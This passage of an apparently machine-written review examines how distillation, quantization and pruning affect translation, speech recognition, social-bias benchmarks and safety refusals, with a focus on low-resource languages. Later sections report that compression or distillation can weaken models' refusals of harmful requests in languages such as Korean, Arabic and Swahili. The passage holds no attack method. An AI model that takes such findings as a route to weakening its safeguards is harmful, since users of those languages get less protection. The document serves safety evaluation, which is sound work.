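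Group weights raised the worst group's accuracy by 3.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 8.6 points. Most of that drop seems to come from the weighting rather than from distillation, because the student trained with group weights and no teacher had an equally low average. The method also needs a group label for every training image.

### Did the rarest languages lose most in translation?

A Microsoft team compared distillation with 8-bit quantization in *Too Brittle To Touch* (2022). For each of eight languages, they trained a model to translate into it from Spanish, Hindi or English. The teacher then translated up to 500,000 further sentences, and the student learned from those translations. No human translations accompanied them, so nothing corrected the teacher's mistakes. The scores are BLEU:

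| Language | Original sentence pairs | Full model | Distilled | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribri | 7,000 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Wixarica | 8,000 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| Mundari | 10,000 | 15.9 | 18.2 | 15.7 |
| Gondi | 26,000 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.8 |
| Assamese | 140,000 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| Odia | 1 million | 27.4 | 20.2 | 21.0 |
| Punjabi | 2.4 million | 38.4 | 32.8 | 27.0 |
| Gujarati | 3 million | 35.9 | 29.8 | 28.4 |

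The paper concludes that quantization is the more consistent method, especially for the languages with the least data. That holds for the first four languages, where quantization changed scores by −0.5 to +1.0 points and distillation by −2.1 to +2.3, but not for all eight. Assamese lost 42% of its score with quantization and only 10% with distillation. The quantized figures for Punjabi and Gujarati also come from a different model, which scored 34.8 and 35.7 before quantization.

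Under both distillation and quantization, the three languages with the most data lost more BLEU points than the four with the least. But a BLEU score of 6 has little room to fall, and distillation does worse on a second measure, which counts shared letter sequences. On that measure, distillation lowered Bribri from 19.3 to 13.2 and Wixarica from 28.0 to 17.3, while quantization left them at 19.4 and 26.8.

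Distillation also needed more tuning. A student design that worked for Gondi and Odia performed poorly for Assamese, and training settings that suited three other languages gave Gondi a score of zero. Extra translations from the teacher helped Odia and Punjabi much more than Bribri and Gondi, probably because weak teachers produced poor examples.

A stronger teacher can reverse the pattern. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) distilled a translation model with 54 billion weights into students with 1.3 billion and 615 million. The students scored 0.5 and 0.3 points higher than models of the same sizes trained without distillation, on a measure based mainly on letter sequences. Languages with little data gained most. The choice of training examples may also matter. *SMaLL-100* (Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues, 2022) distilled M2M-100 using equal samples from every language pair, to protect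 the rare ones. The student performed about as well as a version of M2M-100 that was 3.6 times larger.

### Can distillation help a small speech recognizer?

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, covers 99 languages and comes in sizes from 39 million to 1.55 billion weights. Palmeira Ferraz (2023), in *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models*, first quantized Whisper to 8 bits and checked how each sentence's word error rate changed. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

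Quantization affected men and women, and different age groups, about equally, so it left the existing gaps between them unchanged. Its effect did differ by language. In the largest model, about a quarter of sentences changed by more than 5 points in languages with under 10 hours of training speech, compared with almost none in languages with at least 5,000 hours. Smaller models were more fragile, and in the smallest, almost half the sentences changed.

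Palmeira Ferraz then tried to improve a small Whisper model without quantizing it. He added modules for each language, about 25 million weights, and trained them on some 14 hours of speech per language. In one version, the modules also learned to match the large model's probabilities. These are word error rates, in percent, on recordings from a different collection:

| Language | Large model | Small model | With modules | With modules and distillation |
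|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | 16.8 | 33.5 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| Tamil | 19.3 | 36.2 | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| Thai | 12.6 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 15.1 |
| Czech | 14.4 | 40.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Hungarian | 17.9 | 42.9 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Ukrainian | 8.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| Catalan | 5.6 | 14.6 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Polish | 5.9 | 18.2 | 22.9 | 21.4 |
| Average | 12.6 | 29.2 | 23.6 | 22.8 |

The full method closed 39% of the gap between the small and large models. Nearly all of that came from the modules and the extra training, which lowered the average error rate by 5.6 points. Distillation lowered it by another 0.8. Galician, with only nine hours in Whisper's original training data, caught up with the large model. Ukrainian, Catalan and Polish, which had far more data, did slightly worse than before, probably because the new training speech was too narrow.

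### Is English training data to blame in language models?

Developers of large language models often distil by having the teacher write answers and training the student on them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used this method to pass a large model's step-by-step reasoning to smaller ones, and tested them on mathematics, science and programming. These tests show little about how the students reason in languages other than English.

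*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these students on competition mathematics in ten languages. When the 32-billion-weight student had to reason in the language of the question instead of English, its accuracy fell by 28.8% on average. In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. The researchers didn't compare the students with the same models before distillation, so some of this gap may have existed already.

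Another of their experiments separates the effect of the method from the effect of the data's language. They trained copies of one 8-billion-weight model on reasoning examples, changing only the examples from copy to copy. The table gives scores on exam-style questions when the model reasoned in the language shown.

| Training examples | French | Thai | Marathi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 in English | 66.2% | 52.9% | 31.5% | 15.5% |
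| 1,000 translated from English | 59.5% | 49.1% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| 1,000 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the language | 48.0% | 48.5% | 41.7% | 35.9% |

Training on 1,000 Telugu examples produced more than twice the Telugu score of training on 20,000 English ones. French and Thai did better with the larger English set. So English data can hold back a low-resource language even when the method is the same. The teacher's ability matters too, since examples DeepSeek-R1 wrote in French were much less useful than translations of its English ones.

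Distillation can preserve most of a model's ability when the data are in the target language. *TiME* (2025) distilled a multilingual model into a separate small student for each language. Across seven languages, the students kept 98.4% of the teacher's average score on language-analysis tasks, and over 99% in Irish, which has little training text. These students only had to analyse text, which is easier than writing it. *Kakugo* (2026) trained small language models on text that a larger model had generated for low-resource languages. The trained models scored markedly higher than the original small model in Javanese and Yoruba, but lower in Telugu and Bengali.

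A student model's size also limits how well it handles multiple languages. Payoungkhamdee, Udsa and colleagues (2026) report in *DuDi* that multilingual ability degrades severely in models with under a billion weights, especially in Southeast Asian languages. Their distillation method, which combines feedback on whole answers with feedback on single tokens, outperformed other distillation methods on tests in those languages.

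### Do refusals carry over?

A student model can learn to answer questions in a language without learning which requests to refuse. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach refusals directly by training three open models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The table shows the share of the models' answers to other harmful prompts that GPT-4o judged unsafe, before and after training.

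| Model | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |

The teacher gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, but distillation didn't pass this safety on to the students. Llama's overall change could easily be due to chance. Gemma became much less safe in every set of languages, and only Qwen showed a clearly larger rise in unsafe answers in the low-resource ones. Part of Qwen's rise came from greater fluency. Before training, 87% of its Swahili answers were irrelevant or unintelligible. After training, that share fell by about 10 percentage points, while the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

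The content of the teacher's answers helps explain these results. About a third of the answers carefully discussed sensitive subjects instead of plainly refusing. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on the plain refusals, unsafe answers fell below their original level in Llama (from 12.5% to 5.9%) and Qwen (from 5.7% to 4.0%), but still rose in Gemma (from 5.0% to 12.0%). English data can't explain the results, because the training prompts covered ten languages. A loss of size can't explain them either, because the students were existing models that stayed the same size.

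*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes using the model as its own teacher. The teacher copy receives a harmful request in English, with instructions to reason about its safety, and the student copy receives the same request in a low-resource language. Training brings the student's answers closer to the teacher's, so the method can pass on only as much caution as the model already shows in English.

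## Does compression make language models more biased about social groups?

The damage described so far is mostly lost ability, such as worse translation into Igbo or fewer correct answers in Swahili. Compression could also change what a model writes about people, such as whether it describes an engineer as a man. Early studies mostly reported that compression made language models less biased, while several later ones reported the opposite. Much of the disagreement comes from how the tests score a model that has started to guess.

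### How do the tests measure bias?

One kind of test compares two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as the invented pair "The engineer finished his drawings" and "The engineer finished her drawings". CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and RedditBias work roughly this way. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, and 50% counts as unbiased. StereoSet also includes an option that makes no sense in context, and a model that often picks it gets a low language score.

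The other kind asks a question that the text doesn't answer. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), the options are the person who fits a stereotype, another person, and some version of "unknown". For instance, a text might mention that a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old both phoned a computer helpline, then ask which of them was bad with computers. The right answer is "unknown". Researchers score the answers in two ways:

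stereotyped share = stereotyped answers / all answers

bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers naming the other person) / all answers

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions with 80 "unknowns", 12 stereotyped answers and 8 that name the other person. It also gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in 65% of sentence pairs. If compression then damages the model so badly that it only guesses, its scores change as follows:

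| Measure | Before | Guessing | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped sentence more probable | 65% | 50% | Less biased |
| BBQ, stereotyped share | 12% | 33% | More biased |
| BBQ, bias score | 4% | 0% | Less biased |

The guesses don't depend on anyone's group, but the model looks fairer on two of the measures and more biased on the third.

### Why did early studies find less bias?

Gonçalves and Strubell (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from about 2019 that fill in missing words. They quantized both to 8 bits and also tested distilled versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. These are the StereoSet results, where 50 is unbiased in the first three columns:

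| Model | Gender | Race | Religion | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 60.3 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 84.2 |
| BERT Base, 8-bit | 57.0 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 81.2 |
| DistilBERT | 51.6 | 50.6 | 49.9 | 53.9 |
| RoBERTa Base | 66.3 | 61.7 | 64.3 | 89.0 |
| RoBERTa Base, 8-bit | 62.4 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 83.2 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 64.3 | 61.3 | 65.4 | 89.2 |

DistilBERT looks almost perfectly unbiased, but its language score fell by 30 points, so it could hardly tell a sensible sentence from an unrelated one. DistilRoBERTa kept its language score and nearly all its bias. The 8-bit models lost a little of both. Gonçalves and Strubell acknowledge that language ability fell sharply when distillation reduced bias, but they still suggest compression as a practical way to reduce bias.

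Their tests of Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, also suggest that bias rises with ability. Larger or longer-trained models tended to have both higher language scores and stronger stereotypes. Compression did not always reduce bias, however. On CrowS-Pairs, 8-bit quantization raised the race score of BERT Large, a bigger version of BERT, from 60.4 to 63.1.

Other early results were mixed. Xu and Hu (2022), in *Can Model Compression Improve NLP Fairness?*, found that distilling GPT-2 consistently reduced toxicity and bias. *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that two other teams had found distilled models more biased, and that these studies often relied on ready-made models or on a single measure. Hua, Lotfi and Chen note in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*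 (2026) that a 2023 study by Ramesh and colleagues had mixed results on the bias benchmarks CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues found that moderate quantization did less harm than pruning on a broad set of trustworthiness tests and could improve fairness, but 3-bit quantization tended to make models significantly less trustworthy.

Toxicity tests can also score broken output as an improvement. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, compressed Llama 2 and Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. They used four pruning methods, removing 10–60% of the weights, and three quantization methods at 8 or 4 bits. The models continued provocative prompts, and a classifier rated how toxic the continuations were. Under heavy magnitude pruning, toxicity scores fell close to zero because the model produced gibberish,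 which the classifier rated as harmless.

When the models had to choose between groups in a question, bias stayed about the same or rose under every pruning method except magnitude pruning. Quantization mostly preserved the models' ability, toxicity and overall bias, but pruned models began to behave differently once about 40% of their weights were removed.

Retraining a pruned model can restore its ability without reducing its stereotypes. Xu and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama 2 7B either before or after training it to follow instructions. The models pruned first were more capable and less toxic than those trained first, but they stereotyped more overall. The researchers suspect that the instruction training caused this, because even without pruning, the instruction-trained Tülu 2 stereotyped more than Llama 2.

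### What happened when researchers checked for guessing?

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, gave both kinds of test to the same four models. Two are ordinary chat models, and the other two are students of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the effect of quantizing each model to 3 bits with AWQ:

| Model | Exam questions, accuracy | RedditBias (50 is unbiased) | BBQ, bias score (0 is unbiased) |
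|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 → 42.6 | 73.4 → 66.7 | 3.8 → 13.0 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 70.4 → 60.7 | 72.2 → 61.7 | 4.8 → 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.7 → 74.6 | 74.8 → 73.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 86.0 → 83.5 | 76.9 → 74.1 | 2.6 → 4.3 |

After quantization, all four models look less biased on the sentence pairs, where their scores move closer to 50, but three look more biased on BBQ. To explain this, Marcuzzi and colleagues examined the sentence probabilities and found that quantization had lowered them by similar amounts for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The models had become less certain about both, so their sentence-pair scores don't show that they had become fairer.

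Random guessing would bring the BBQ bias score to zero, so it can't explain the increases, but missing answers might explain part of them. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable answer to 22% of BBQ questions, up from 2%, and the score excludes these questions.

The 4-bit AWQ version of the same model gives cleaner evidence. It did as well as the original on exam questions and failed to give a usable answer to only 2.4% of BBQ questions, but its bias score still rose from 3.8 to 7.0. The other three models' bias scores changed by less than a point. Damage can also lower the bias score. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, Llama-3.1-8B's exam score fell to 47.5% and its bias score to 2.3.

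Another benchmark, WinoBias, tests whether a model can identify whom a pronoun refers to. In one sentence, an attendant reminds a driver to pick up the boss, and "her" refers to the driver. The 3-bit R1-distilled Qwen model took "her" to mean the attendant, whose job is more stereotypically female, and then based the rest of its reasoning on that mistake. Quantization tended to widen the accuracy gap between sentences that fit a stereotype and those that contradict one.

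Marcuzzi and colleagues also conclude that quantization makes models' decisions less fair, but some of their evidence is inconsistent. In one test, models predicted from short descriptions whether men and women had high incomes. The gap between the sexes in Llama-3.1-8B's predictions was 6.1 points at full precision, 9.9 with 3-bit AWQ, 0.4 with 4-bit AWQ and 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ. Each change was statistically significant, but the gap didn't consistently widen with more compression, and it was widest in the 8-bit version, the least compressed of the three.

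Quantized models also wrote toxic text less often when the researchers explicitly asked for it. At 3 bits, the toxic share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers fell from 89% to 52%. This fall is less likely to come from broken output than the one in the pruned Llama 2 models, because the researchers used another language model to discard answers that didn't follow the instruction and checked that shorter answers didn't explain the fall. The differences in toxicity between groups rarely changed by more than 5 points.

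### Did 3-bit models fall back on stereotypes?

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tracked three chat models' answers to individual BBQ questions as they lowered the models' precision. They used 12,148 questions whose right answer was "unknown" and asked each one five times, with some randomness in the answers. They then took the questions to which the full-precision model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization.

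| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

The paper's averages imply that when compression to 3 bits introduced a stereotyped answer to a question, the model gave that answer about nine times out of ten.

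Perplexity was a poor measure of this damage. It rose much less in Mistral than in Qwen, but the share of questions that drew new stereotyped answers was three times as large in Mistral. The paper overstates this by calling the damage invisible to perplexity, which nearly doubled in Phi at 3 bits. The abstract also gives the perplexity increase at 4 bits as under 3% in all three models, but the paper's table lists 4.0% for Qwen and 10.5% for Phi.

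Rath and Maliakkal conclude that quantized models lose some of their ability to withhold judgment and fall back on stereotypes from their training text. Their averages support the first claim better than the second:

| Answer | 16-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 76.4% | 63.1% |
| Stereotyped | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The other person | 6.1% | 12.7% |

The paper gives the first two rows, and the third is the remainder, since there are only three options. Stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points and answers naming the other person by 6.6. The bias score that Marcuzzi and colleagues use would therefore have barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.5. The 3-bit models named someone without evidence more often, but on average the extra answers were split about evenly between the stereotyped person and the other person.

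The count of newly stereotyped questions can't show decreases in stereotyping because it includes only questions that started with no stereotyped answers. Among questions that the full-precision models almost always answered with the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% after compression.

The change can still harm people, since a user of the 3-bit models would get a stereotyped answer to about one such question in four, up from about one in six. Mistral may also have moved towards stereotypes. At 3 bits it gave the stereotyped answer more than a third of the time, which is more often than if it had guessed among the three options, but less than the half expected from guessing between the two people.

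### How much can change behind a stable average?

Hua and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, with 10 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights, 50 quantized versions and 13 sets of test questions. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 11.4% of the average bias scores showed a statistically significant change. Increases and decreases were about equally common. Plain 8-bit rounding changed about 2% of the scores, and the 4-bit methods changed 9–13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

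Many individual answers changed even where the average didn't change significantly. About 13–14% of answers flipped on BBQ and on a word-association test, and 21% flipped in a test of longer conversations. The 21% figure may be too high because a language model judged whether those answers were harmful. When the researchers checked its judgments by hand on similar tests, only 64% of the changes it had reported were real.

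As with pruned image classifiers, uncertain answers were the most likely to change. On BBQ, 21% of the most uncertain answers changed after quantization, compared with 6% of the least uncertain. To test whether uncertainty makes answers flip, Hua and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to be more or less certain before quantizing it to 4 bits. More answers flipped when the model was less certain, although the training may also have changed the model in other ways.

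The BBQ flips differ in kind from those that Rath and Maliakkal found. Hua and colleagues took the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer, instead of letting the model write one. On this measure, "unknown" had a probability near zero, so most of the flips were probably switches from one person to the other rather than from "unknown" to a stereotype.

### Does compression affect any group consistently?

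Hua and colleagues found large changes in bias for particular groups, but the direction varied between models. On BBQ questions about men, the share of biased answers rose by 1.6 points across all the quantized models, and by 18.6 points in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-0.5B. On questions about short people, it fell by 1.1 points overall and by 14.1 points in a 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B. These two extremes come from different models, although the paper presents them as a contrast within one. The increase in the 0.5B model was also not specific to men, since its share of biased answers to questions about women rose by 17.0 points.

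The paper lists the groups with the largest changes, but the tests include few questions about some of them, which makes large swings likely by chance. BBQ has only 64 questions about short people. The conversation test has 61 about pansexual people, and the share of harmful answers to these fell by 53 points in one quantized model and rose by 61 in another.

Studies of broader categories also point to different groups:

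- Age: in Xu and colleagues' tests of Llama 2 13B, the bias score for age rose by 9.4 points with 8-bit quantization and 10.6 with AWQ. For combinations of race and gender, it fell by 1.2 and 1.5.
- Social class: Rath and Maliakkal found the largest increase in stereotyped answers on questions about socioeconomic status, 9.8 points at 3 bits. They also tested age, gender, race and religion.
- Religion and gender: Marcuzzi and colleagues found that quantization raised BBQ bias about religion in both kinds of model, and about gender only in the ordinary chat models. They didn't test age or social class.

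Marcuzzi and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects as largely consistent across groups, because the categories with the most bias before quantization usually still had the most afterwards. A category such as race averages over several groups and many more questions, so its ranking can stay stable even though the results for small groups are erratic. None of the studies shows that compression reliably harms one group more than others.

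Gonçalves and Strubell note that the stereotypes in their bias tests are mostly Western, and that earlier critics found sentence pairs in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs that don't express a widely recognized stereotype. Most of the evidence is in English, although researchers have also tested compressed models for bias in Dutch, Spanish, Turkish and French.

### Does African American English suffer more?

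A model can also serve a group badly by handling its dialect less well. Xu and colleagues measured Llama 2's perplexity on tweets in African American English and in English typical of white Americans. They also compared its perplexity on African American English literature and on a general collection of books. The uncompressed model already predicted African American English less well. Pruning and quantization raised perplexity in both varieties, and the gap did not shrink.

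Xu and colleagues conclude that compression maintains the model's dialect bias. That doesn't show unequal damage, because a gap that doesn't shrink could have stayed the same or grown.

The gap between the two dialects was large before compression. With half its weights removed, the model predicted standard English better than the full model predicted African American English. Xu and colleagues argue that a speaker of standard English could therefore get better service at half the price. This assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of weights, which unstructured pruning doesn't guarantee. The texts in the two dialects also differ in subject and style, so dialect may not explain the whole gap.

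## Does safety fail first in languages other than English?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Compression could weaken those refusals in Arabic or Swahili without reducing the model's general ability in that language. A developer who tested only general ability would then miss the problem.

"Safety fails first" can mean that refusals start to fall at milder compression than ability does, for example at 8 bits when exam scores don't fall until 4 bits. It can also mean that, at a given level of compression, refusals fall by a larger share than ability in the same language and model. This second comparison depends on how ability is scored. Suppose compression lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 80% to 68% and its score on four-option questions from 60% to 51%. Both fall by 15%. But guessing would earn 25% on the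 questions, so the model has lost 9 of the 35 points it had above chance, or 26%.

### How large is the gap before compression?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that models are consistently less safe in low-resource languages. The best-known figures come from older models. In a 2023 study, GPT-4 complied with harmful requests 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. A 2024 study found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

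Newer open models still refuse harmful requests much less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones, averaged over several model families. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) warns that speakers of the languages with the least text may get systematically weaker protection.

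Closed models don't all follow this pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), 22 of 61 configurations of models from five closed families were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Severe mistranslations in the test produced some of the outlying results. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found, in a ten-language test with human annotators, that safeguards in other languages tended to be only slightly weaker than in English.

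Poor understanding doesn't fully explain the gap. The study that found 43.9% refusal in low-resource languages also used the models' activations to score how harmful requests were. In most of 23 languages, this score ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models often answered harmful requests even though their activations indicated harm. Even before compression, then, testing a model's ability in a language can't replace testing its refusals.

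### What happened in Korean and Arabic?

The main evidence on compression comes from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026). They quantized three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights in five ways. FP8, LLM.int8() and SmoothQuant use 8 bits for weights and activations. The first two compute new scales while the model runs, whereas SmoothQuant fixes its settings in advance. AWQ and GPTQ store the weights in 4 bits.

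Each version answered 315 harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic three times. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or irrelevant). The table gives the percentage of safe answers at full precision and the change in percentage points after quantization.

| Model and language | Full precision | FP8 | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ |
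|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 | – | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9 | −2.4 | −1.1 | – | −5.6 | −7.0 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1 | +0.5 | +1.7 | – | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −5.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | −1.5 | −3.6 | −5.4 | −7.2 | −16.5 |
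| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | −0.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |

The table omits SmoothQuant for Gemma because it broke the model, which then produced nonsense almost every time.

At 4 bits, safe answers fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English, in every model and with either method. In Llama with GPTQ, they fell by about 5% of their starting level in English, 55% in Korean and 52% in Arabic. FP8 changed little in any language. Repeated runs of the unquantized Llama in Korean had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so Llama's 8.4-point loss in Korean could be partly chance. The GPTQ losses in Arabic for Llama, and in both languages for Qwen, are much larger than the variation between runs.

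Al Hakim and colleagues conclude that quantization harms safety most in languages other than English. That conclusion depends on whether the quantized models replaced safe answers with harmful ones or with nonsense, which doesn't help anyone cause harm.

### Did unsafe answers rise, or nonsense?

These are the percentages before and after GPTQ:

| Model and language | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
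| Gemma-7B, English | 6.9 → 6.1 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 40.8 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 30.3 → 28.9 | 12.4 → 14.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 |
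| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 |

Llama's 16.5-point loss in Arabic, the largest in the study, came entirely from a rise in invalid answers. Unsafe answers fell by 6 points in Arabic and also fell in Korean. English was the only language in which GPTQ made Llama give more unsafe answers. In Arabic, GPTQ mainly made Llama less usable, and about half its answers were already invalid at full precision.

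The nonsense answers could still be masking some loss of safety. Among Llama's intelligible answers, the unsafe share rose from 40% to 50% in Arabic and from 63% to 75% in Korean. But with AWQ, the Arabic share fell to 31%. The requests that still got intelligible answers may also differ from the rest, so these shares are weak evidence for or against a loss of safety.

Qwen gives better evidence because most of its answers were intelligible and safe before compression. GPTQ raised its unsafe answers by about 3 points in both Korean and Arabic but by only 0.2 points in English. We would expect this pattern if safety weakened more outside English, but 3 points is only about ten requests out of 315. The paper's standard deviations for unsafe answers repeat those for safe answers in every row, probably by mistake, so we can't tell how much the unsafe share varied between runs. Invalid answers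 rose by more than unsafe ones, which suggests that Qwen lost ability in these languages as well.

A test without an "invalid" category can give the opposite result. On two English tests that scored only whether an answer was harmful, the version of Gemma that SmoothQuant had broken counted as unsafe 100% of the time. On the test with three labels, the same model gave no unsafe answers in any language.

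The results may also not extend to the languages with the least text, which do not include Korean or Arabic. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that African languages together supply less than 0.5% of the documents in FineWeb2, a large collection of web text in languages other than English. Small models may not answer well enough in many of these languages for a safety test to be informative. In Zhang and colleagues' distillation study, for example, most of Qwen3-8B's original Swahili answers were unusable.

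### Did ability fall as well?

Al Hakim and colleagues didn't measure ability in Korean or Arabic, so neither meaning of "first" can be tested in those languages. Other studies suggest that ability probably fell. Chimoto and colleagues applied GPTQ to Llama-3.1-8B with English calibration text, as in the method's original settings, and found less damage in English than in any of the nine other languages they tested.

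Pruning also damages the same model unevenly across languages. *UniComp* (2026) reports exam scores for Llama-3.1-8B after Wanda removed half its weights. The score fell from 69.8% to 58.8% in English, from 53.0% to 37.3% in Arabic and from 55.8% to 37.3% in Korean. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured above that level, the model lost 25% of its score in English, 56% in Arabic and 60% in Korean. Pruning is a different kind of compression, but these results show that Llama could lose many safe answers in Arabic and Korean even if compression did not specifically damage refusals.

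The GPTQ version of Llama has both refusal and ability results in English, and whether refusals fell more than ability depends on the ability test. Refusals fell by 5% of their starting level. Accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, fell much more, from 76.5% to 34.7%, a loss of 55%. Accuracy on a test of social stereotypes fell less than refusals did, from 78.8% to 76.6%, a loss of 3%. When the model's answers to general instructions were compared with an older model's, the result changed by only 1 point.

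### Did bias grow in other languages?

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested bias in English, French, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. Four of these languages appear in MBBQ, a multilingual version of BBQ that measures both accuracy and bias for each model in each language. The table gives both as percentages before and after GPTQ. The bias scores cover the questions whose correct answer is "unknown", and a score of 0 means no bias.

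| Language | Llama, accuracy | Llama, bias | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 78.8 → 76.6 | −0.2 → 0.2 | 82.4 → 79.0 | −0.4 → −0.4 |
| Spanish | 74.7 → 69.4 | 0.2 → −0.4 | 76.1 → 70.6 | −0.5 → −0.2 |
| Dutch | 71.8 → 67.9 | 0.0 → 0.2 | 73.6 → 69.9 | 0.1 → −0.1 |
| Turkish | 55.8 → 50.5 | −0.1 → −0.1 | 63.0 → 59.0 | 0.1 → 0.3 |

Accuracy fell more in each of the other three languages than in English, and the same was true of Gemma. Bias scores hardly changed, so on this test accuracy declined before fairness did.

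However, a bias score can stay stable while the answers get worse. On Spanish questions that gave too little information to answer, Llama correctly chose "unknown" 68.1% of the time before GPTQ and 58.1% afterwards. The bias score barely changed because stereotyped answers and answers naming the other person remained almost equally common. The balance was similar, on average, in Rath and Maliakkal's English tests.

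The other bias results are mixed. Excluding the broken Gemma, scores on paired sentences moved in both directions, by up to 3.5 points in English and 1.3 in French. The abstract says that quantization "consistently degrades fairness and safety", but Qwen's overall score on StereoSet improved with all five methods. The paper also reports conflicting results for a toxicity task. With GPTQ, Llama's score on comments that mention social groups falls from 0.739 to 0.737 in the main table, but from 0.567 to 0.446 in the appendix.

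### Does keeping important weights at 16 bits protect safety?

Al Hakim and colleagues propose rounding only the weights that matter least for safety and fairness. They estimate a weight's sensitivity on a set of examples by squaring the slope of the loss for that weight and averaging over the examples. Each weight's safety score is then

(sensitivity on harmful requests) − β × (sensitivity on ordinary instructions)

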